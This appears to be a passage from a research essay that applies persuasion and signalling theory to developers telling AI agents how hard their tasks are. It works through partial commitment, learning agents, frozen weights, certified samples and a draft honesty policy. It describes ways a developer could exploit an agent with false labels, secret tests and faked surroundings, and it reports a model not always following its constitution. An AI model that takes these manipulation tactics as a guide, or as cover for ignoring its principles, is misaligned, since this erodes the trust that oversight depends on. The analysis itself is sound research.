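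Persisting after the hopeful label gives the agent 0.3 − 0.7s, so it follows the label as long as s is at most 3/7. With s = 0.2, it persists on 44% of all tasks and gains 0.16 per task on average. The figures are the same for a committed developer that mislabels a fifth of the hopeless tasks, but here the developer has made no promise. With s = 0.5, the agent stops on every task, even though it and the developer want the same thing on 65% of them. Labels can therefore be credible without commitment, but only if the developer and the agent want the same thing often enough.

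Lipnowski and Ravid study the case where the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, as in the running example. They call a payoff securable if some disclosure policy would give the sender at least that much after every message. They prove that a sender can do better than by saying nothing only if the higher payoff is securable. In the running example, every disclosure policy has at least one label that leaves the agent too doubtful to persist, so no payoff above 0 is securable and cheap talk doesn't benefit the developer.

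The same result can be shown on a graph of the developer's payoff against the agent's belief that the task is within reach. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 from there on. A committed developer can connect any two points on the graph with a straight line. The line from belief 0 to belief 1/2 has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, which is the commitment payoff. Without commitment, every label in use must be worth the same to the developer, so it can only use horizontal lines, and none above 0 passes over a belief of 0.3. (The best payoffs across all priors form the graph's concave envelope with commitment and its quasiconcave envelope without it.) Lipnowski and Ravid also show that, with finitely many states and actions, almost every prior falls into one of two groups. Either cheap talk already gives the sender its favourite outcome, or commitment would make it strictly better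 off. In the running example, the two groups divide at a prior of 1/2.

Their example with quick and slow methods, from the first section, avoids this problem only because the agent's coin toss after "slow" makes the two labels exactly equally valuable to the developer. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small random quirks to the sender's preferences that only the sender knows. He finds that persuasion is then generically impossible when the two parties' preferences are statistically independent.

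In the example, a developer that privately values a slow attempt at slightly more than 2 says "slow" on every task, and one that values it at slightly less than 2 never does. Either way, the agent learns about the developer's preferences but nothing about the task. An agent is unlikely to know a real developer's preferences precisely, so this kind of communication is a weak answer to the sceptic. The case of the developer that wants to save computation is a stronger answer, because that developer's preferences do depend on difficulty.

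### How much commitment is enough

A developer might also keep to its rule some of the time. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this partial commitment with a sender who publicly announces a reporting rule before learning the state. With a fixed probability ρ, the message follows the rule. Otherwise the sender looks at the state and sends whatever it likes. The receiver knows ρ but can't tell whether the rule produced the message it received.

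In the running example, a developer that nothing binds will say "within reach". At least a fraction 1 − ρ of the out-of-reach tasks therefore get the hopeful label, whatever the rule says. The most credible rule is the plain truth, which adds no further mislabelling. Even then, the label persuades only if

0.7(1 − ρ) ≤ 0.3, so ρ ≥ 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Above this threshold, the rule itself can mislabel some out-of-reach tasks. The developer wants 3/7 of these tasks in total to get the hopeful label. If the rule mislabels a fraction x of them when it binds, then (1 − ρ) + ρx = 3/7, so x = 1 − 4/(7ρ).

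| Probability that the rule binds (ρ) | Best rule's own rate of mislabelling | Agent's posterior after "within reach" | Share of all tasks on which the agent persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0 (not enough) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 (not enough) | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0 | no rule | 0.30 | 0 |

A developer that ignores its own rule on 40% of tasks does just as well as one that never does, provided it makes the rule stricter to compensate. The sceptic therefore has to show that developers ignore their own rules on more than 3/7 of tasks. But a developer close to that threshold can lose everything if it becomes slightly less reliable.

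Lipnowski and colleagues show that both features are general. Whenever commitment has value to the sender, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a slight drop in credibility causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. Such a drop almost never happens at full credibility. The exceptions are cases where the receiver takes the sender's favourite action only after ruling out some state completely, as when an agent persists only if certain of success.

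When ρ is exactly 4/7, the agent is indifferent after "within reach", and the developer gets 0.6 only if the agent persists anyway. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), by the same three economists, considers a receiver that breaks ties against the sender. A developer with ρ above 4/7 could get such an agent to persist by mislabelling slightly less, and would still get very close to 0.6. At 4/7 it cannot do this and gets 0.

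The threshold depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If the prior probability that a task is within reach is p (and p is below 1/2), the condition becomes

ρ ≥ (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)

The threshold is 1/3 for p = 0.4, 8/9 for p = 0.1 and about 99% for p = 0.01. Encouragement therefore requires the most reliable developers on the problems that agents are most likely to give up on. The threshold also depends on the agent's payoffs. If the agent loses nine times as much from a fruitless run as it gains from a success, it needs a posterior of 0.9 to persist, and the threshold at the original prior of 0.3 rises from 4/7 to 20/21.

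Reliability may also vary with the task. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their results to this case, giving the example of an autocrat who may be more likely to influence the media when the economy is rich in resources. In the running example, only the developer's reliability on out-of-reach tasks matters, since it would say "within reach" on the others anyway. If a developer followed its rule on 65% of all tasks but all its lapses fell on out-of-reach ones, it would follow the rule on only half of those, which is below the 57% threshold, and the agent would ignore its labels.

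Unreliable labels have the same effect on the agent whoever writes them. Suppose the developer always tells the truth, but 20% of the labels that agents see come from invented test situations and another 30% come from users, and both groups of labels mark every task as achievable. If the agent can't tell the sources apart, ρ is 0.5 and it ignores all the labels, including the developer's true ones. The sceptic's points about tests and users therefore apply even to an honest developer. But if the developer removed half of the users' unreliable labels, ρ would rise to 0.5/0.85, or 0.59, and the agent would start to use the labels.

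In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied the degree of commitment in experiments and found that people respond to partial commitment roughly as the theory predicts. But they also found "commitment blindness", in which some senders communicated too little when the receiver couldn't verify the information. Developers could make the same mistake with difficulty labels and get less out of their commitment than the table suggests.

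### When a little commitment still helps

The running example has a sharp threshold because the agent has only two options. Lipnowski and colleagues give an example with three, in which a head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report. The same example works with tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are within reach, and the agent can choose a long run, a short run or stopping. To the agent, a long run is worth 1 if the task is within reach and −1 if it isn't, a short run is worth 3/4 or −1/4 in the same two cases, and stopping is worth 0. The agent therefore makes a long run if it is at least 3/4 sure that the task is within reach, stops if it is less than 1/4 sure, and makes a short run otherwise. The developer values long runs at 2, short runs at 1 and stopping at 0.

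Without labels, the agent makes a short run on every task and the developer's payoff is 1. With full commitment the developer gets 1.5, and the same is true whenever ρ is at least 3/4. Between 2/3 and 3/4 the payoff is 2ρ, so it declines to 4/3 as ρ falls to 2/3. Below 2/3 it drops to 1.

The agent can benefit from a less reliable developer. Under full commitment, its average payoff is 1/4, the same as without labels. When ρ is 2/3, the developer's best rule is to tell the whole truth, because anything less would make the hopeful label too weak to produce a long run. The agent then averages 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust. It can't happen in the running example, where the label "out of reach" is already always true under the best rule, so a less reliable developer has no more bad news to reveal.

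When the agent can choose any amount of effort, even very weak commitment can help. *Bayesian Persuasion under Partial Commitment* (Min, 2021) shows that the sender's payoff never falls as the probability of commitment rises. It also studies the model behind the earlier example about hours of work, in which the sender always wants somewhat more than the receiver does. However large this conflict is, both parties are strictly better off with partial commitment than with cheap talk, and better off still with full commitment.

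A version of the hours example shows how this can work. The agent's ideal length of work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours, and the developer always wants 6 hours more. This gap is much too large for cheap talk to convey anything, so the agent works 5 hours on every task. Now suppose a rule binds the developer just 10% of the time. The rule is to state the exact ideal length if it is below about 5.13 hours and otherwise to say "long". When the rule doesn't bind, the developer always says "long". The agent can trust an exact figure, because the developer gives one only when the rule binds. If the agent hears "long", it does best by working about 5.13 hours.

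The agent's average squared error falls from 8.33 to 7.90. The developer's average loss falls by the same amount, because it is always the agent's plus 36 (the square of the 6-hour gap). The improvement is small, but the developer didn't have to reach any threshold to get it. Whether the sceptic is right that weak commitment is useless therefore depends partly on the decision the label informs. An agent that adjusts a budget of hours can use slightly reliable labels, while one that only chooses whether to persist or give up may not be able to.

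### Whether the agent can learn how reliable the labels are

These models assume that the receiver knows ρ. This matters because an agent that thinks ρ is 0.5 stops on every task, even if the true figure is 0.9. Zhang and Li (2026) drop this assumption in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*. Their receiver doesn't know the sender's rule and never sees whether it was binding. Before the main interaction, a trusted certifier shows the receiver a sample of earlier recommendations and the true state in each case.

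The receiver only needs to learn how often each recommendation accompanies each state. In the running example, a developer that is always bound and mislabels 3/7 of hopeless tasks looks identical to one that is bound 80% of the time and whose rule mislabels 2/7 of them. The agent doesn't need to tell them apart, because it can respond to both in the same way. Zhang and Li also prove that only the binding part of the policy can produce recommendations the sender dislikes. If records showed that at least 4/7 of hopeless tasks had been labelled "out of reach", an agent could conclude that the developer was bound often enough, provided the agent was right that the developer always wants it to persist.

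But the sender in this model can't influence the sample, and the certifier guarantees that the same policy still applies afterwards. If the developer chose the records, it could leave out its lapses, and the agent would again have to trust the developer. Zhang and Li also assume the policy is already in place and don't show that a sender would choose to adopt it.

A developer could follow its announced procedure and still mislead the agent. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only some of the results. For example, a developer might promise to report the results of ten trial attempts at a task, then run extra trials and mention only the encouraging results from those. The sender can't obtain its full commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver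 is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run and the sender would gain from selective disclosure after its best experiment. If either condition fails, the sender may still be able to obtain that payoff. The first condition seems likely to hold for AI systems, because an agent usually has little idea how many trials a developer can run.

### Repeated dealings and the first move

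Developers and agents interact many times, but Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information Bargaining* that repetition doesn't automatically give the sender the advantage that Bayesian persuasion assumes. In the standard model, the sender benefits both from knowing the state and from proposing a disclosure policy first, which the receiver can only take or leave. Over a long series of interactions, the receiver could also commit first, by refusing to follow any labels until the sender adopted a more truthful policy.

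In the running example, the agent loses nothing by making this threat, because it gets 0 on average whether it follows the developer's best policy or ignores every label. If the agent committed first to persisting only when the hopeful label was always true, the developer's best response would be to tell the truth and get 0.3, since anything else would bring it 0. Bargaining theory leads to the same result. If the developer mislabels a fraction r of the hopeless tasks, it gets 0.3 + 0.7r and the agent gets 0.3 − 0.7r. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard account of a fair agreement, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. That product is 0.09 − 0.49r², which is largest when r = 0, so the parties would agree on full truthfulness. Even a developer that could bind itself perfectly might therefore get only 0.3.

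Lin and colleagues tested their argument by having language models play both roles, with instructions to be rational and self-interested. Two of the five models they tried, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed an initial check against problems with known solutions. In long-run persuasion games where the same player always made the proposal, o3 as the proposer earned an average of 0.66 out of a possible 0.67. When the players took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49. Each average comes from only 12 runs, and the models were solving a game whose rules they knew in full. The results support the claim that going first matters, but they don't show whether an agent working on a task would hold out for better labels.

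An agent could hold out only if it carried its refusal from one task to the next, or if many copies of it followed the same policy. An agent that sees one label in one prompt and remembers nothing afterwards can't punish a developer by itself. The developer also trains the agent, and so influences whether the agent bargains at all.

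## The view that training supplies commitment

An agent that remembers nothing from one task to the next still carries the effects of its training. Suppose a developer trains it on many tasks with a difficulty label in each prompt, and rewards it according to how each run turns out. If tasks labeled "within reach" usually end in reward, training will make the agent more likely to persist when it sees that label. The developer doesn't have to announce a disclosure policy or promise to follow one. The agent responds to the average reward on tasks with that label, which already reflects the developer's lapses and honest mistakes.

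In the running example, suppose the developer mislabels 30% of the hopeless tasks. In 1,000 training tasks, the agent sees "within reach" 510 times, and the label is right 300 of those times. An agent that persists whenever it sees the label gains 300 and loses 210, so training reinforces persisting. If the developer put the label on every task, the agent would gain 300 and lose 700, and training would teach it to ignore the label. A developer that wants agents to act on its labels therefore has a reason to keep them fairly accurate, even though it has promised nothing.

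### A developer that never commits

Lin and Chen model an agent that learns in this way over T rounds. At the start of each round, the agent uses the history so far to decide how it will respond to each possible label. The developer, who may know this plan, then chooses a disclosure policy. The task's difficulty and the policy determine the label, the agent acts on it, and both receive their payoffs. The agent gets feedback, which can be as little as its own payoff. It never sees the policy and doesn't need to know the prior.

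Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk coincide in this setting because the developer never binds itself to a policy that the agent knows. Lin and Chen show that, over many rounds, a developer without commitment can still get close to its commitment payoff (0.6 in the running example) if the agent learns well enough.

Regret measures how well an agent learns. It is the total reward the agent would have received if it had always responded to each label with the single action that turned out best for that label over all the rounds, minus the reward it did receive. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the developer does.

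Swap regret uses a stricter comparison, which also takes into account what the agent did. For example, it covers the case where the agent should have stopped every time it heard "within reach" and made a short run. An agent with little swap regret also has little regret, but the reverse isn't always true. Lin and Chen note that algorithms with either guarantee exist, and that an agent can get such a guarantee by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each label.

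### How close the developer gets to the commitment payoff

Let U* be the developer's payoff with full commitment, Reg(T) the agent's total regret after T rounds, and SReg(T) its total swap regret. Against a no-regret agent, the developer can get an average payoff of at least

U* − Θ(√(Reg(T)/T))

and against a no-swap-regret agent it can get no more than

U* + O(SReg(T)/T)

where Θ and O stand for multiples that don't depend on T. To reach the lower bound, the developer only has to use one fixed policy in every round and know a limit on the agent's regret. The upper bound holds even if the developer knows the agent's algorithm and changes its policy every round.

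Both limits can be worked out in the running example. Let δ be the agent's average regret per task. If the developer mislabels a fraction r of the hopeless tasks, the agent gains g = 0.3 − 0.7r per task by following the label. An agent that ignores a fraction f of the hopeful labels loses f × g, so f can be at most δ/g. The developer therefore gets at least (0.6 − g)(1 − δ/g), which is largest when g = √(0.6δ).

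The upper limit follows from comparing the agent with one that always stops. The agent's average payoff can't be below −δ, so the hopeless tasks on which it persists can outnumber the achievable ones by at most δ, as a share of all tasks. Achievable tasks make up 0.3 of the total, so the agent persists on at most 0.6 + δ of all tasks.

| Agent's average regret (δ) | Developer's best fixed rate of mislabelling | Least persistence the developer can count on | Most persistence it can get |
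|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.455 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.552 | 0.601 |
| 0.0001 | 0.42 | 0.585 | 0.6001 |

The developer's shortfall shrinks much more slowly than the agent's regret. With the algorithms Lin and Chen mention, a hundred times as many tasks would reduce average regret by a factor of about 10 but the developer's shortfall by a factor of only about 3. Imperfect learning also matters more when tasks are harder. If only 1% of tasks are within reach, full commitment is worth 0.02 to the developer, and an average regret of 0.001 can reduce this to 0.012.

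A developer can't beat the upper limit by winning the agent's trust and then exploiting it. Suppose it labels 1,000 tasks truthfully and then labels every task "within reach", and that the agent follows the labels for as long as its total gain from doing so is positive. The agent gains 300 in the truthful period and then loses 0.4 per task on average, so it starts ignoring the labels after about 750 more tasks. By then it has persisted on 300 + 750 = 1,050 of 1,750 tasks, or 60%, which is the upper limit.

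### Learners that a developer can exploit

Low regret is enough to hold the developer to about 0.6 when there are only two actions, but it may not be enough when there are more. Lin and Chen prove this for mean-based algorithms, which almost always choose the action with the best total record for the current label. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. In the proof, the sender uses two labels truthfully for half of the rounds and then swaps their meanings.

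The earlier example with long and short runs, in which full commitment brings the developer 1.5 per task, shows how it could benefit. (A long run is worth 1 or −1 to the agent and a short one 3/4 or −1/4, depending on whether the task is within reach, and the developer values them at 2 and 1.) Suppose it uses three labels, A, B and C, on 3,200 tasks:

| Tasks | Label | Within reach | Out of reach | Agent's choice |
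|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 800 | A | 300 | 100 | Long run |
| First 800 | B | 100 | 300 | Short run |
| Next 2,400 | C | 1,200 | 400 | Long run |
| Next 2,400 | A | 0 | 800 | Short run |

In the second period, the developer uses label A only for hopeless tasks. The agent keeps making short runs on them because short runs after A did well earlier. Throughout the period, the total from short runs after A is never worse than the total from stopping, though by the end the two are equal. The developer earns 5,200 in all, or 1.625 per task, more than it could get with commitment.

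The agent has no regret about label A. It gained 200 from long runs and lost 200 from short ones, and no single action would have earned it more than 0. But it has a swap regret of 200, because it would have avoided that loss by stopping instead of making short runs. An agent with low swap regret would have learned that its short runs after A were all failing. The theorems show what a good enough learner could do, but they may not apply to trained large language models, because reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee low regret of either kind.

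The upper bound also assumes that the agent has no private information, and a language model may have some about difficulty. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, fitted a linear model on 600 mathematics problems to predict, from a reasoning model's internal state at each step, how much more reasoning it would do. The predictions were close on new problems, for models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The amount of reasoning left is only a proxy for difficulty, and it doesn't show whether the model will succeed. But if the agent does know something about a task that the developer doesn't, the developer may be able to get more than U* even from a no-swap-regret learner. (In the running example, persistence would still be at most 0.6 + δ, since that limit depends only on the agent doing almost as well as if it always stopped.)

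### Frozen weights

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they deploy it. Suppose an agent trained on the 3/7 rule has learned to persist whenever it sees "within reach", and its weights are now frozen. If the developer keeps to the rule, the agent persists on 60% of tasks. If the developer instead says "within reach" on every task, the agent persists on all of them, so the developer gains 0.4 per task and the agent's average payoff falls from 0 to −0.4.

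This breaks a premise in the first step of Lin and Chen's model, that the agent chooses its response in every round from the history up to that round. In the model, a task mislabelled today therefore affects how the agent treats tomorrow's label. A frozen agent uses the same response in every round whatever its losses, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of deployed tasks. After 100,000 training tasks under the 3/7 rule and a million deployed tasks that all carry the hopeful label, its average regret is about 0.36 and it has persisted on about 96% of all tasks. The upper limit of 0.6 + δ still holds, but it no longer constrains the developer much.

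Training on more accurate labels doesn't protect the agent. If the developer had told the whole truth in training, the agent would have learned the same response and would be just as exposed. A developer that planned to exploit the agent might even prefer truthful labels, since they teach the response faster. In this case, training makes the agent believe the developer without making the developer trustworthy.

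Users who call every task achievable can also exploit the agent's habit of following the label. If they write 30% of the labels and the developer mislabels 30% of the hopeless tasks it labels, the agent sees "achievable" on 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 51% of hopeless tasks. Following the label is not worthwhile at that rate, but a frozen agent keeps following it.

### What retraining on deployment records would restore

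If the developer regularly retrained the agent on what happened in deployment, mislabelling would again have consequences. Suppose an agent trained on the 3/7 rule, so that following the label has given it a net reward of 0. The developer then retrains it on the full record after each of 12 equal periods, and the agent follows the label in the next period only if doing so has been worthwhile so far. The agent can lose at most 0.4 per task in one period, or about 0.033 per task over all 12. The developer can therefore get persistence on at most 0.633 of the tasks, instead of all of them. More frequent retraining would bring this closer to 0.6. The developer could still exploit the last period, because no retraining would follow it.

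The records would have to include the labels as the agent saw them and the payoff from each run. They wouldn't have to show whether each task was achievable, because payoffs are enough for a no-regret algorithm. But once an agent has learned to ignore the label, it stops collecting evidence that the label has improved. It would have to persist on a labelled task now and then to find out whether it has.

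The main difficulty is that the developer does the retraining. It could leave out the runs that went badly, or reward the agent for persisting whatever the outcome. (If it can set the agent's reward, it may not need the label.) Even if the developer trains the agent honestly, the agent learns to avoid wasted effort only if the reward counts effort as a loss. Regret is a difference in reward, so an agent that lost no reward for wasted computation could persist on every hopeless task and have no regret. Retraining therefore limits what the developer can gain from false labels only if something prevents the developer from choosing the runs and the reward to suit itself.

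An agent with a memory of earlier tasks could learn from deployment without any change to its weights, as long as the developer didn't also control what went into the memory.

### A certified sample before deployment

In Zhang and Li's model, the receiver learns from a certified sample of labels and true states in a single period before deployment, rather than continually. It uses the sample to update its beliefs about which of several known types of sender it faces. A public test then checks whether following every label it might see would be in the receiver's interest, given those beliefs. If the sample passes, deployment begins with uncertified labels and a policy that binds only with probability ρ. If the sample fails, the sender can't communicate and the receiver acts on its prior.

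For example, suppose an agent knows that its developer's rule binds on 70% of tasks and that the developer says "within reach" whenever the rule doesn't bind. The agent thinks the developer is equally likely to be cautious or careless. A cautious developer tells the truth whenever the rule binds, so it mislabels 30% of hopeless tasks. A careless developer uses the 3/7 rule when bound, as if it had no lapses, so it mislabels 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%. Before seeing any records, the agent expects a rate of 45%, which is too high, so it ignores the label. Zhang and Li give a formula for how many certified records are enough. In this example, 207 records give a cautious developer at least a 95% chance of passing the test.

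After a sample passes, the agent does best by following the labels, and a developer that isn't bound can do no better than send the label it would have sent anyway. A frozen agent therefore has good reason to follow the labels, even though it learns nothing more after deployment. The developer doesn't have to be bound every time, as long as it is bound often enough to stay above the 4/7 threshold.

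It might seem that a training run could serve as the certified sample. To do so, it would have to meet several of Zhang and Li's assumptions:

- The sender can't influence the sample. In a training run, the developer chooses the tasks, writes the labels and decides which runs to keep.
- Nothing is at stake for either side while the sample is being collected. A developer has a lot at stake in training, because it determines how the agent will respond later.
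- The sample shows the true state in every case. After a failed run, the developer may not know whether the task was out of reach.
- The same policy and environment continue into deployment. With an ordinary training run, nothing stops the developer from changing how it writes its prompts the next day.

Zhang and Li say that if the sender chose the messages in the sample, or had something to gain from them, the model would also have to cover the sender's incentives at that stage. They add that "calling the same data 'training' would not make those requirements disappear." A certifier would have to be able to check the training records and confirm that the developer was still using the same policy after deployment.

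The environment can change even if the developer is honest. Suppose an agent trains on tasks of which 30% are within reach, and 30% of the rest are wrongly labelled "within reach". The developer then deploys it on tasks of which only 10% are within reach. Even if the developer follows exactly the same labelling rule, the probability that a task labelled "within reach" is within reach falls from 0.59 to 0.27, and the agent should now ignore the label.

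The agent's abilities also change during training, so the difficulty of each task changes too. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. They tested several methods of estimating a problem's difficulty by comparing the estimates to the model's current failure rate. All the existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while two separate measurements of the current failure rate differed by about 0.17. The errors began to grow after roughly 40 training steps. A label based on old failure rates may therefore be "out of reach" for a task the model has since learned to do. In the running example, "out of reach" is always true, so an agent trained on those labels would give up on such a task.

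### Models trained with difficulty tags

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a paper on difficulty labels in reinforcement learning, observes that training methods increasingly use a prompt's difficulty instead of only describing it. Most of these methods use difficulty to choose a reasoning model's training problems or allocate computation. A few also train the model to link a stated difficulty to a level of effort, which is closer to what the argument about learned labels requires.

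In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to begin each answer with the tag "Easy" or "Hard". In the first stage of training, the tags came from a dataset that rates mathematics problems from 1 to 9. Problems rated 5 or below got "Easy" and a short solution, and the rest got "Hard" and a long one. In the second stage, the correct tag depended on the model's own ability. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and the correct tag was "Easy" if its success rate was above a threshold. It received a reward for the right answer, a smaller one for the right tag, and another for brevity if it had chosen "Easy".

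A user can also choose the tag instead of the model. Huang and colleagues put the same tag on every problem in four test sets and measured accuracy and average answer length in tokens (the units of text a model produces). They presented this as a test of user control, but it also shows how the model responds to false tags. The model itself had rated as easy over 99% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, and had rated as hard most of the competition problems in the two AIME sets.

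| Test set | "Easy" on every problem | Model's own tags | "Hard" on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6%, 1,652 tokens | 21.3%, 16,890 tokens | 21.7%, 17,563 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 896 tokens | 19.2%, 15,749 tokens | 22.1%, 16,115 tokens |
| MATH500 | 70.8%, 653 tokens | 74.0%, 3,196 tokens | 71.2%, 5,960 tokens |
| GSM8K | 90.8%, 314 tokens | 91.0%, 349 tokens | 92.6%, 2,058 tokens |

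The tag had a large effect even when it was wrong. On AIME 2025, tagging every problem as easy shortened the answers by 94% and roughly halved accuracy. On GSM8K, tagging every problem as hard made the answers almost six times as long but raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. The objection about frozen weights predicts this behaviour. The model had learned to act on the tag, and its weights didn't change when the tag stopped matching the problem.

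The evidence is limited because these tags work partly as instructions. Training paired "Hard" with long answers, so the model may have learned to write at length after that tag without learning anything about its chances of success. The tags also have the opposite effect from the labels in the running example, where the developer gets more effort by making a task sound easier. And the model never had to choose between continuing a long run and giving up.

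Huang and colleagues didn't go on to train the model with false tags, which would have shown whether it learned to discount them. It might not have learned to discount a false "Hard", because their reward doesn't penalize long answers after that tag. It would more easily learn to discount a false "Easy", because that tag makes it miss problems it could have solved.

Zhou and colleagues tie effort to difficulty through the training budget. Their method estimates the current model's failure rate on each problem from recent attempts, giving more weight to those it would be likely to make now. On easy problems, the model gets fewer attempts, a tighter length limit, and a smaller reward for a long correct answer than for a short one. On hard problems, it gets more computation to explore solutions. They report shorter answers on easy problems and better accuracy on hard ones.

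They also found that choosing training problems by difficulty, without changing the budget or the reward, made little difference to how much the model wrote. On the easiest problems in a standard test set, a model trained on randomly chosen problems averaged 357 tokens, and models trained on problems chosen for their difficulty averaged between 326 and 359. An agent can learn what a difficulty label is worth only if it sees the label and its reward depends on how much effort it spends in response. It isn't enough for the developer to know the difficulty and use it in training.

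## The view that published policies and reputation supply commitment

An agent with frozen weights can't penalize the developer for a false difficulty label, but the developer will usually train another model after it. If the next model learns how the developer treated the last one, a false label today makes later labels harder to believe. The next model can also compare that record with the developer's published policy. On this view, the developer is committed to accurate labels because it wants future models to believe it.

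### How a policy reaches later models

When a company publishes a policy, the policy and what employees, journalists and critics write about it go online, and developers collect much of that text to train later models. Forethought counts this public record as a reason to adopt an honesty policy early. A company could fake the record in its training data, but Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to distinguish real online conversations from synthetic ones, or may assign a low probability to a company going to that trouble.

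Policy text can reach a model. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values that wasn't in its instructions for the conversation. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training. But Anthropic included it deliberately, and a model would probably remember much less of a policy that appeared in its training data only among billions of web pages. A model that remembers a policy also may not follow it. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that Claude doesn't follow its constitution 100 percent of the time.

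The doubt about faked evidence came up again in the discussion of Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), which concerns deals with AI systems. Mikhail Samin commented that an AI can't easily verify that a lab has signed a contract rather than faked the AI's surroundings. Nardo had no clever solution but thought the problem depended on how the lab deploys the system. If the lab filters and edits everything the system sees, it can fake almost anything. If the system moves freely around the internet, faking its surroundings is much harder, just as a video call is harder to fake than an email. Nardo had also come to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. Nobody signs a difficulty label, so its credibility would have to come from the company's own record.

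### The governance in Forethought's draft

Forethought's draft honesty policy is a template for an imaginary AI company. Its central promise is that the company won't intentionally deceive a model inside specially marked passages, and most of the rest explains how anyone could tell whether the company had kept it.

The company would log every authorized use of the markers, and every unauthorized use it knew of. Each quarter, a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report on whether the company had followed the policy. The company would encourage employees to blow the whistle on violations and promise not to retaliate. It would also report on compliance in its model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models.

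Forethought also wants the models to see this evidence. Where practical, the developer would add its internal records to the training data, including usage logs, code and staff conversations about the policy. It would also promise not to filter out examples of its violations, so that later models could learn about any violations as well as the policy.

There are two exceptions. False statements may appear inside the markers in the first stage of training, because a model needs to learn accurately how people discuss and misuse the markers. The company may also test a model on false marked statements if the model has to withstand arbitrary inputs and the company can't filter the markers out, but it must first train that model not to treat the markers as a sign of truth.

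Forethought asks for "salience", because a policy is useless to a model that can't recall it. The company would check that its models can answer questions about the policy, and that they bring it up in their reasoning when it matters, such as when deciding whether to trust somebody who offers a deal. If researchers create a version of the model without knowledge of the policy, they may still deceive it in experiments, but they may not make it false offers of cooperation.

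### What the draft would require of difficulty labels

Forethought wrote the draft for offers and deals, and it doesn't cover most difficulty labels. Outside the marked passages, it mainly forbids deceptive offers of cooperation. An engineer who told a model in an ordinary prompt that a hopeless task was solvable wouldn't violate it. The company couldn't solve this by marking every label, because Forethought intends the markers for rare occasions when a model might doubt a statement and the company would lose something significant if it did. A week-long attempt at a famous conjecture might qualify, but routine coding tasks wouldn't.

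The draft forbids intentional deception, so a company that wanted to cover its difficulty labels would have to show a reviewer what it believed when it wrote the prompt. Along with each label, it would have to log its estimate of the task's difficulty, where the estimate came from and when it made the estimate. The reviewer could then distinguish an honest mistake from a lie without having to know whether the task was really feasible.

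Another problem with the 3/7 rule is that it has the developer say "within reach" about tasks it believes are hopeless. In the ordinary sense of the words, that is intentional deception, however a well-informed agent would interpret it. The developer could avoid this by writing "this task drew label A under our published rule", which is always true. The policy would then have to state how often hopeless tasks get label A and what share of all tasks are hopeless, and the agent would have to know both figures. The log would also have to include the random draw for each task, or the reviewer couldn't tell a permitted mislabelling from an extra one.

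The developer would also have to say how many prompts were exempt. Suppose one prompt in ten is a secret test of persistence that always carries the hopeful label, and the agent can't tell which prompts are tests. The rule then applies to the other 90% of tasks, and the developer has to lower its mislabelling rate on those from 43% to about 37% to keep the agent at even odds.

### How patient a developer has to be

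Suppose that all this works, and that each model generation learns whether the developer kept its policy with the previous one. The developer gets 0.6 per task for each generation in which it follows the 3/7 rule. If it breaks the rule, it labels every task "within reach" and gets 1 instead for that generation, because the current model's weights are frozen. Every later model then ignores its labels, and the developer gets 0.

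Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a unit of payoff one generation from now. Keeping a policy worth v in each period is at least as good as breaking it if

v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − v

δ must be at least 0.4 for the 3/7 rule and at least 0.7 for full truth, which is worth 0.3 per task. Full truth requires a more patient developer because the developer gives up 0.7 in the current period to keep future payoffs that are only half as large per task as under the 3/7 rule.

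The discount factor here covers more than impatience. It also falls if the company might not exist in two years, or if difficulty labels might no longer matter to the next model. And it assumes that every breach comes to light. If later models learn of a breach only with probability q, the condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − v)/(qv)

| Chance that later models learn of a breach (q) | Lowest δ for the 3/7 rule | Lowest δ for full truth |
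|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

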